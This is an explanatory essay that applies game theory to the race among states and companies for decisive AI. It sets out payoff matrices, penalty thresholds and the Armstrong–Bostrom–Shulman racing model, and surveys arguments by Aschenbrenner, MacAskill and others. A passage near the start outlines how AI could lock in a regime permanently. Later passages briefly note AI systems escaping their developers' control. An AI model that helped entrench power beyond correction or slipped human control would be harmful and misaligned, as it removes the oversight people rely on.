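# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes the effort to prevent AI-enabled lock-in

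## Lock-in, rivals and the payoffs that define each game

Suppose two states each have the chips, electricity and researchers to build a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each government believes that the first to build one could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals and keep them from recovering, and could then make its control permanent. Each has to decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do.

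Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, classifies situations by how each side ranks the possible outcomes. The three rankings that matter most here are the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. The remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is enforcement, for a stag hunt it is assurance that the other side will hold back, and for chicken it is commitment under the threat of a disaster that would strike both sides.

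### How AI could make rule permanent

Lock-in is a state in which a group has entrenched its power or values so firmly that hardly anyone could ever reverse them. Lock-in is AI-enabled when the group uses advanced AI to achieve it.

The philosopher William MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a condition that a society cannot leave. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he argues that this definition misses rulers who could change course but never do, which he considers a central case. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less so afterwards. Lock-in is then a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary between it and other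 lasting effects of history.

Past regimes had to rely on people. Rulers died, successors had their own ideas, and soldiers sometimes refused to fire. Advanced AI could loosen all of these limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters much more easily than that of human ones. Better surveillance would help it find opponents before they organised. The same surveillance could catch a bioterrorist or a group plotting a coup, so a government would not need bad motives to build it.

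MacAskill's Forethought essay sets out how a dominant power might fix a constitution for good:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making disloyal systems.
3. It stores copies of the AI's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves, in several places, so that no single attack can destroy them.
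4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they have not drifted from their goals.

The reloading step removes the problem of succession, because the founders' interpreter never dies. A ruler might also stay in power through copies of himself. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, trained a close imitation of himself and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The whole apparatus would not have to be ready on the first day. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it implies that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the tools for permanent rule.

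Much of this is conjecture, and MacAskill says he is not confident such events will occur, only that they are likely enough to matter a great deal. The weakest step is probably the training. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines whether a leading state could guarantee not to use its AI to trample others, notes that developers already find it difficult to steer AI behaviour reliably. Making a behaviour persist through many generations of systems, each helping to build the next, would presumably be harder. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". He may be right, but this hardly changes the decision for a government that fears subjection over the next few centuries.

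### Who is playing, and over what

The players in these contests are states, companies, and factions within a state, such as officers or officials who might use AI to seize power at home. The Forethought essay notes that the eventual hegemon could be a company or a country, and that a regime could lock in its rule within its own borders without dominating anyone else. A faction's bid for power is therefore dangerous even if no state dominates the others.

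The players may value outcomes differently. A company that holds back may lose its market, while a state may lose its independence. A faction might gain from a race that its country loses. States are also less unified than the theory assumes. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate without a world government, Oye (1985) notes that governments, unlike the prisoners, hunters and drivers of the classic stories, have factional and bureaucratic troubles and may fail to carry out the strategy they have chosen. The matrices below nonetheless treat each player as a single decision-maker.

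Three decisions are also easy to confuse: whether to build decisive AI, whether to attack a rival's project, and whether to entrench oneself once ahead. Each has its own payoffs and can be a different game. Two states might each be content to leave the other's data centres alone as long as the other did the same, as in a stag hunt, but still want to build decisive AI whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If sabotage risked starting a war that both saw as the worst outcome, the decision whether to attack would look more like chicken.

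By the time a leader can entrench itself, its rivals have few moves left, so the choice is mostly the leader's. It could decline, and MacAskill grants that even a world dictator might later cede power, but he expects a strong temptation to keep it, since continued power helps protect whatever its holder values. What rivals expect the winner to do also affects their decision to build advanced AI, because a state that trusted the winner to leave it alone would have less to fear from coming second. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers, as one safeguard, an AI that refuses to help create a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee against violating other states' sovereignty. But a technique that can lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in malicious principles.

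Below, "restraint" means holding back from a bid for decisive AI power, and "racing" means making one. Game theorists usually call these moves "cooperate" and "defect".

### Four payoffs

With two players and two moves there are four possible outcomes, and each player attaches a value, or payoff, to every one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry that its author revised in 2025, gives the standard letters:

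- R, the "reward", is a player's payoff when both hold back.
- T, the "temptation", is its payoff when it races alone.
- S, the "sucker" payoff, is what it gets when it holds back and the rival races.
- P, the "punishment", is its payoff when both race.

The payoffs need not be selfish. A government that cared about everyone's welfare would still rank the four outcomes, and that ranking defines the game. For most purposes, any payoff numbers in the same order would work.

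Where lock-in is at stake, much depends on S, the payoff for holding back while the other side does not. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a study of why states that want only safety still threaten one another, Jervis (1978) writes that this outcome can ultimately mean loss of sovereignty. Jervis also explains why states can often take that chance. Adam Smith told a friend who feared that war would ruin England that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation", and a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. Lock-in would take away the chance to respond, so for a state that expects it, S is far worse than being cheated on an ordinary arms agreement.

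Two definitions are enough to solve the games. A dominant move is a player's best move whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves where neither player gains by changing only its own move, though the outcome may still be bad for both players.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the matrices below, state A chooses the row and state B the column, and each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. The numbers come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are each three higher than Clifton's, which removes the minus signs without changing the game.

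| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better to race in either case, so racing is A's dominant move, and since the game is symmetric, it is B's as well. Both race and each gets 1, although each would have had 2 if both had held back.

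Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. If both states are racing, one that stops on its own sees its payoff fall from 1 to 0. If both are holding back, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by racing. If only one is racing, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by joining in. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is T > R > P > S. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Better information about the rival's intentions would not help, because neither side's choice depends on them.

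### The stag hunt

Exchange the values of R and T, and the game changes character.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A prefers to hold back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A prefers to race. Neither move is dominant, because each state does best by matching the other.

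In two equilibria, the states make definite choices. In one, both hold back, and a state that raced alone would fall from 3 to 2. In the other, both race, and a state that stopped alone would fall from 1 to 0. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but a state that doubts that its rival will hold back has a reason to race, and its doubts can be enough to make the rival race too. In a third equilibrium, each state chooses at random and holds back half the time. This equilibrium is fragile because the slightest change in what either state expects makes one of its moves better than the other.

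A stag hunt requires R > T, P > S and R > P. T can be larger than, smaller than or equal to P. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the two are equal, because a hunter who goes after hares catches the same number whatever the partner does.

### Chicken

The third matrix contains a disaster.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

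If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A wants to race. If B races, A loses 1 by holding back and 10 by racing, so A wants to hold back. Each state now prefers to do the opposite of what the other does. The pure-strategy equilibria are the two outcomes in which one state races and the other holds back. The state that holds back would rather be the one racing, but it would do worse if both raced. The general condition is T > R > S > P.

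The danger is that the matrix doesn't determine which state yields. Clifton points to a further equilibrium in which each player chooses at random. With these numbers, each state holds back nine times in ten. Against such a rival, restraint results in −1 one time in ten, an average of −0.1. Racing results in 1 nine times in ten and −10 one time in ten, which also averages −0.1. Since neither move does better, neither state has a reason to change its odds, and both race together one time in a hundred. These odds depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, so a larger disaster would make racing rarer in this equilibrium, though never impossible.

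### Harmony and deadlock

In the game called harmony, restraint is each state's dominant strategy. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 2, T = 1 and P = 0, for example, a state does better to hold back both when its rival holds back (3 against 1) and when its rival races (2 against 0). Mutual restraint is the only equilibrium, and states can reach it without a treaty. A government would see AI this way if it thought that a lead was worth nothing and that every additional project raised the risk of an accident.

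In the opposite case, Deadlock, T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, so racing is dominant and both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Two governments could be in this position if each were confident of winning, even though at least one would be wrong. By their own estimates, no agreement to hold back would leave them better off, so they would have no reason to build trust or set up enforcement.

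Political scientists have often overlooked deadlock and harmony. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts they are used to explain. Oye turned this warning into advice that scholars who see conflict should consider deadlock before asking why states failed to realise a common interest, and that those who see cooperation should consider harmony before asking how states overcame the temptation to defect. Similarly, an AI race between two governments does not by itself show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since they would also race in a deadlock, or in a stag hunt where each expected the other to race.

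### Two questions that sort the games

Two payoff comparisons largely distinguish the games. A player that is sure its rival will not race would still race if T is larger than R, and Clifton calls the difference between them "greed". A player that is sure its rival will race would race too if P is larger than S, a difference called "fear".

| Game | Race if sure the rival holds back? | Race if sure the rival races? | Equilibria in definite moves |
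|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Deadlock | Yes | Yes | Both race |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Both hold back, or both race |
| Chicken | Yes | No | One races and the other yields |
| Harmony | No | No | Both hold back |

The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock give the same answers, so telling them apart also requires comparing R and P. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. "Greed" is a slightly unfair word for the first difference. A government might want to race unopposed because it hoped to rule the world or because it feared that its rival would later change its mind, and the matrix does not show which.

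The payoffs can also change. Jervis lists what makes cooperation more likely: larger gains from mutual restraint, smaller gains from exploiting the other side, smaller losses from being exploited, larger losses from mutual conflict, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate. Large enough changes in the payoffs turn one game into another. If the payoff from mutual restraint (R) rises above the payoff from exploiting the other side (T), a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. If mutual racing becomes so dangerous that its payoff (P) falls below the payoff from being exploited (S), the prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken.

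Rivals may also have different payoffs from each other. If state A has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and state B those of a stag hunt, A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, and both will end up with an outcome they like less than mutual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on B knowing how A ranks the outcomes. If B instead has the payoffs of chicken and knows that A will race, B will yield and A will race alone. When the prize is permanent rule, the state that is more afraid of a joint disaster could therefore end up ruled by the other.

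### Where the games come from

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment in early 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a game with these payoffs a hundred times to see whether people would settle on the Nash equilibrium. Flood and Dresher seem to have seen the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story for an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In it, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

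The stag hunt, which is much older, comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz used it in 1959 to show how hard it is for states to achieve common interests with no authority above them. Oye objects that Rousseau had used it to show that people could cooperate temporarily without any lasting obligation. Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove.

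Officials ranked outcomes this way long before the theory existed. Jervis reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if Russia alone built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favoured building. Its author plainly thought that Britain should build if Russia did but, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Without a value for that outcome, we cannot tell whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

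## The prisoner's dilemma and the case for enforcement

Like the Seistan memorandum, many arguments about AI leave out one of the four outcomes. The full case that rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma over decisive AI rests on five premises:

1. The first to build decisive AI gains a lasting advantage.
2. Living under a rival's advantage is the worst outcome.
3. Racing alone is better than mutual restraint.
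4. Mutual restraint is better than mutual racing.
5. Nobody can punish a player that promises restraint and then races.

| Premise | What it adds | If it fails and the rest hold |
|---|---|---|
| The first gains a lasting advantage | A higher T and a lower S | No change, as long as the order of payoffs survives |
| A rival's advantage is worst | P > S | Chicken |
| Racing alone beats mutual restraint | T > R | Stag hunt |
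| Mutual restraint beats mutual racing | R > P | Deadlock |
| Nobody can punish a cheat | Nothing, but it leaves the payoffs alone | A large enough penalty changes the game |

People usually believe the three inequalities hold because a lasting advantage is at stake, but a prisoner's dilemma can arise without one. For example, two countries that subsidise their shipbuilders can be in a prisoner's dilemma over a few per cent of the market.

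The premise about living under a rival is also stronger than necessary. The game requires only that each government prefer racing together to standing aside while the other races. A government might have that preference even if it thought human extinction far worse than foreign rule, as long as it thought extinction unlikely enough.

### Who argues this way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the coming decade of AI. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just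 as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if AI rapidly improved itself. He also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could lock in his power with robot soldiers and police that would never rebel.

Aschenbrenner therefore finds the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that two governments worried enough about AI to negotiate would also see that if they fell a few months behind, they might never catch up. Each would be tempted to break the agreement and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had disarmed completely, one could have overwhelmed the other by secretly rearming, and he thinks a treaty on AI would be equally fragile.

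In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that stopping alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute cited an announcement by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba of a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, made the same argument against an American bill in September 2026. ITIF (2026) argued that China will not stop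 because the United States does, and that a ban would let it gain "a decisive lead". Companies also cite competition from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI warning the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

The think tanks describe what happens if America stops and China does not. That supports the claim that racing against a rival who races is better than stopping alone (P > S), which is equally true in a stag hunt and in deadlock. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that a government would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner argues that it would, because the prize for breaking out would be too tempting, but the others mostly leave this unstated.

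The same gap appears in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which opposes racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. The paper presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. It lists the belief that some rival is racing or soon will among the assumptions behind that case. In a real prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the better move whether or not a rival raced, so someone who relies on that assumption may well be in a stag hunt.

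If so, what China is doing matters a great deal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers published their best models' weights. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April that China appeared to be in "a different AI race" from American companies, which want the most capable systems regardless of cost. But Aschenbrenner's warning was about what Beijing will do once it "wakes up", and none of this proves that China would hold back if it came to believe that AI could give it a decisive advantage.

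### How decisive a lead would be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aim their main factual objection at the lasting advantage. People who favour racing seem to imagine a threshold, some level of capability at which the leader can overpower anyone below it. Progress may be smoother than that. An AI at level 30 might defeat a rival at level 15 and yet give no decisive edge over one at level 29. The leader would then have to be far ahead, and there are several reasons why it might not get there:

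- Catching up may be easier than leading. Each further gain at the frontier may take more computing power than the last, while followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs.
- Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has been slow to make manufacturing faster.
- Spies can steal a model. On a five-level scale of security, where the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, observers generally put AI companies at two or three.
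- A state that sees defeat coming can sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

Abiri cites figures from early 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. A narrow gap on benchmarks would not reassure Aschenbrenner, who thinks a few months could be decisive once AI is doing the research. He agrees that theft is a risk, and thinks security at American laboratories is so poor that China could easily steal the key algorithms or the weights. He concludes that the United States should lock the laboratories down, while the philosophers conclude that a decisive lead is less likely than people suppose. Both could be right, since he is recommending a policy and they are making a forecast.

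The usual reply is that AI will improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress also makes humans more likely to lose control, in which case no state holds the advantage. They don't consider any of these points conclusive. The objection is a reason to lower T, the expected value of racing alone, but nobody can yet measure by how much, and the dilemma remains as long as T stays above R.

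### Fear of the rival, and the temptation to race alone

Feith and Aschenbrenner both give reasons to fear living under a rival's advantage. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that the contest will decide whether AI serves "systems that restrain power" or ones that concentrate it. Aschenbrenner points to China's internal repression and its designs on Taiwan. He concedes that Beijing might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence, but he does not want to depend on that. Elsewhere he writes that anyone would find it difficult to resist using such power to crush dissent. If so, a Chinese official also has grounds to fear an American victory, and the premise that living under a rival's advantage would be very bad holds for both sides.

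The argument is weakest in how it compares a rival's domination with catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's domination, but they don't pursue the point. If a race made extinction likely enough, the game would become chicken.

Aschenbrenner gives a safety argument for racing alone. In a close race, neither side could risk slowing down, but a country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment or use much of its computing power to make its systems controllable. This makes the temptation payoff, T, attractive even to a government that doesn't want to rule anyone. But a lone racer would still face several of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Its systems might escape its control, a group at home might seize them, or a frightened rival might go to war before the lead became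 permanent. A government that took these dangers seriously could prefer mutual restraint to a race it was sure of winning, and its game would then be a stag hunt.

### Players that would rather race than pause

Supporters of a tough line on China can still believe that both sides would be better off holding back. Beall (2025) urged a House committee to get AI to American soldiers and spies faster, but said in the same testimony that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Beall thought a deal with Beijing might be possible if verification proved workable. This position fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player wants to win the race but would rather both sides held back.

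Others don't want the pause at all. ITIF (2025) argued that prohibiting advanced AI would not make the United States safer and would halt scientific progress. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes the calls for a ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with technological growth. For people with these views, R is lower than P, so they are in deadlock, and a guarantee that China would also stop should not change their minds. Much of what they say about China therefore responds to an objection they don't need to answer.

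Two arguments could lead a careful government to the same position. AI might cure diseases and make countries richer, and a pause would delay these benefits. Safety research may also need more capable systems to study and to work with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply to the second argument that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability, so they will have learned less by the time any given danger appears. Several of the dangers are also political, and better alignment techniques would not stop the loser of a race from starting a war.

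The American public seems closer to Beall than to the think tanks. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current, unregulated development. The institute is an advocacy group, though, and the published answers do not show how respondents would rank a pause that China ignored.

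Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their objections into numbers by revising the matrix three times:

| Stage of their argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than it looks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation reduces the risks further | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

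They ask readers to attend only to the order of the payoffs, and that order shows that making the race more dangerous does not by itself get anyone out of the dilemma. At the third stage they write that racing is no longer dominant, which is true only of strict dominance. A state that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so it has no reason to stop. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last revision, when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation to reduce the risks. Someone who doubts that states could cooperate that well can accept every earlier revision and still conclude that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, or on the edge of one.

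### An early model of careless racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models how competition could make developers careless. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

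A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen safety *s* and one of them considers cutting a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × e. On the other hand, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and on those occasions the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance at

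s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity, to e = 0.5, removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five. When two teams race with e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, each would still have won half the time, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5.

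Both teams therefore lose by competing, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a team's best level of safety depends on what the others choose, and no team can opt out of building.

Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds if each team knows its own capability, or if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that can see a close competitor cuts safety to stay in front. Still, full openness can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in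 a larger field.

Armstrong and his co-authors left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. That omission is serious where permanent rule is at stake, since some people may have that preference. Within its limits, the model supports merging projects, building trust, and agreeing to be more careful than competition allows, though a team can gain by breaking such an agreement.

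### How large the penalty must be

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back. If one of them races, inspectors catch it with probability *d*, and it then suffers a penalty *F*. Racing alone is now worth T − *d* × *F* on average, and keeping the agreement is worth R. Keeping it is the better choice when

d × F > T − R.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first matrix, T − R is 1. That figure could be far too small if racing alone would bring permanent security from every rival, so the table also includes a government that values racing alone at 100, for which T − R is 97.

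| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if T = 4 | Penalty needed if T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | more than 1.1 | more than 108 |
| 50% | more than 2 | more than 194 |
| 10% | more than 10 | more than 970 |

The order of the payoffs was enough to identify the game, but the penalty needed to deter a government depends on how large the payoffs are. Although both governments in the table are in a prisoner's dilemma, a sanction that would deter one might be trivial to the other.

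A penalty that deters a state from racing alone can still leave it afraid that its rival will race. In the first matrix, a state that expects its rival to race gains 2 by racing too, since P is 2 and S is 0. If every racer faces an expected penalty of 1.5, the payoff from racing alone falls to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual restraint, but the payoff from racing together falls only to 0.5, still above the 0 for restraint against a racing rival. The result is a stag hunt, in which restraint still depends on trust. Once the expected penalty exceeds 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so neither state has to trust the other.

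All this assumes that someone can still collect the penalty. A state that has already gained a decisive advantage can ignore it, so the only detection that counts is detection in time. Early discovery has a compensating benefit, because it can stop the project and deprive the cheat of its prize. If a cheat caught in time ends up with R − *F*, the condition becomes

d × F > (1 − d) × (T − R).

When the chance of detection is 50%, early discovery lowers the penalty needed in the T = 4 case from 2 to 1. At 10%, the penalty falls only from 10 to 9, so early discovery helps little when inspectors miss nearly every violator.

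Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) stress in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that punishment between countries works only if they can detect cheating. Frontier development may continue to need huge computing clusters, which inspectors can watch fairly easily, although better algorithms could erode this advantage. Inspection may also reveal sensitive information. Armstrong and his co-authors give a reason to worry about this, since a state that learned its rival was close behind might cut corners. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a state is complying without disclosing how capable it is.

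### Who could punish a superpower

No court can use fines to make the United States or China give up a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who want enforceable agreements, admit to a "paucity of concrete proposals" for enforcing them and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. Sanctions might deter the government in the table's middle column, but probably not one that expected either itself or its rival to rule permanently.

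Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the nearest existing example, and the Trump administration has loosened them. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", but according to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, such controls have to be weighed against other interests, such as American dominance of the world market. The controls are in any case a poor model for enforcement, because a penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying. China faces the controls whether or not it races, so they may slow it down but give it no reason to hold back.

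Sabotage would be quicker, because a cyberattack or a missile could halt work at a data centre almost at once, and a rival wouldn't need anyone's permission. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the threat of sabotage might buy time, but they are unsure whether to recommend it. If AI projects became hard to hack, only missiles would be left, and a state that misjudged what a data centre was doing could start a nuclear war by striking it. If states will face the same choice again, they can also punish a cheat by racing in the next round.

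Aschenbrenner's enforcer is the United States. He wants a coalition of democracies to build a commanding lead and, once it is clear that the coalition will win, to offer its adversaries a deal. The adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which ultimately depended on American military power.

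However, this enforcer would appear only after the race. Until then, as he acknowledges, the laggards would have a strong incentive to strike before the leader pulled irreversibly ahead. The arrangement might well be better than a close race, but the leader would have escaped the dilemma only by winning. To Beijing, that would look like the worst outcome in the argument, softened by a promise that China could not enforce.

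### Who could punish a company

A company is easier to deter, because it operates under a government that can inspect its buildings, question its staff and imprison its executives. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, would reportedly make prison a penalty for executives. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post that puts the sentence at 20 years. Prison matters because a fine can take no more than a company owns. A company that expected to dominate the economy might willingly risk bankruptcy, but its managers may be less willing to risk 20 years in prison.

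Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to want such a law, as long as it binds their competitors too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed much milder legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports safety experts' objection that it would still allow dangerous progress. Sanders and Casar were still pressing for their ban in December. Howell's *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) argues that AI leaders should find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, that advice will fail, because each would do better to break a voluntary agreement.

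Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, can see arguments for a temporary pause but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. His objection points to the limit of domestic enforcement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that lawmakers in Britain have a bill of their own to ban superintelligent AI. Neither country's law, however, can bind a laboratory in China. A government that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma with another state also has a motive to go easy on its own companies, because delaying them gives its rival more time.

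## The stag hunt and the case for assurance

Nobody can easily punish a superpower, so it matters whether the superpowers are in a game where cooperation depends on punishment. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they are not. They accept the assumptions that lead people to favour a race to superintelligence, and try to show that, given those assumptions, each state should hold back as long as its rival does. The title alludes to calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI. Such a project was the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress in 2024.

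### From the case for racing to the case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman find two assumptions behind the case for a race:

1. The first state to build a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what a superintelligence could do.

The first assumption is demanding. The advantage has to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The advantage also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country can't dominate an enemy that can still threaten its cities.

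If both assumptions hold, a race could start a war. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not retaliate with full force. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes this unlikely. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, since China would have more reason to attack the project if it could not steal the work.

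A race could also end with nobody in control. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the first assumption makes it worse, because a system able to overwhelm every army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. They argue that it also makes it more likely, because a sudden leap in ability would leave engineers little time to develop controls that still worked.

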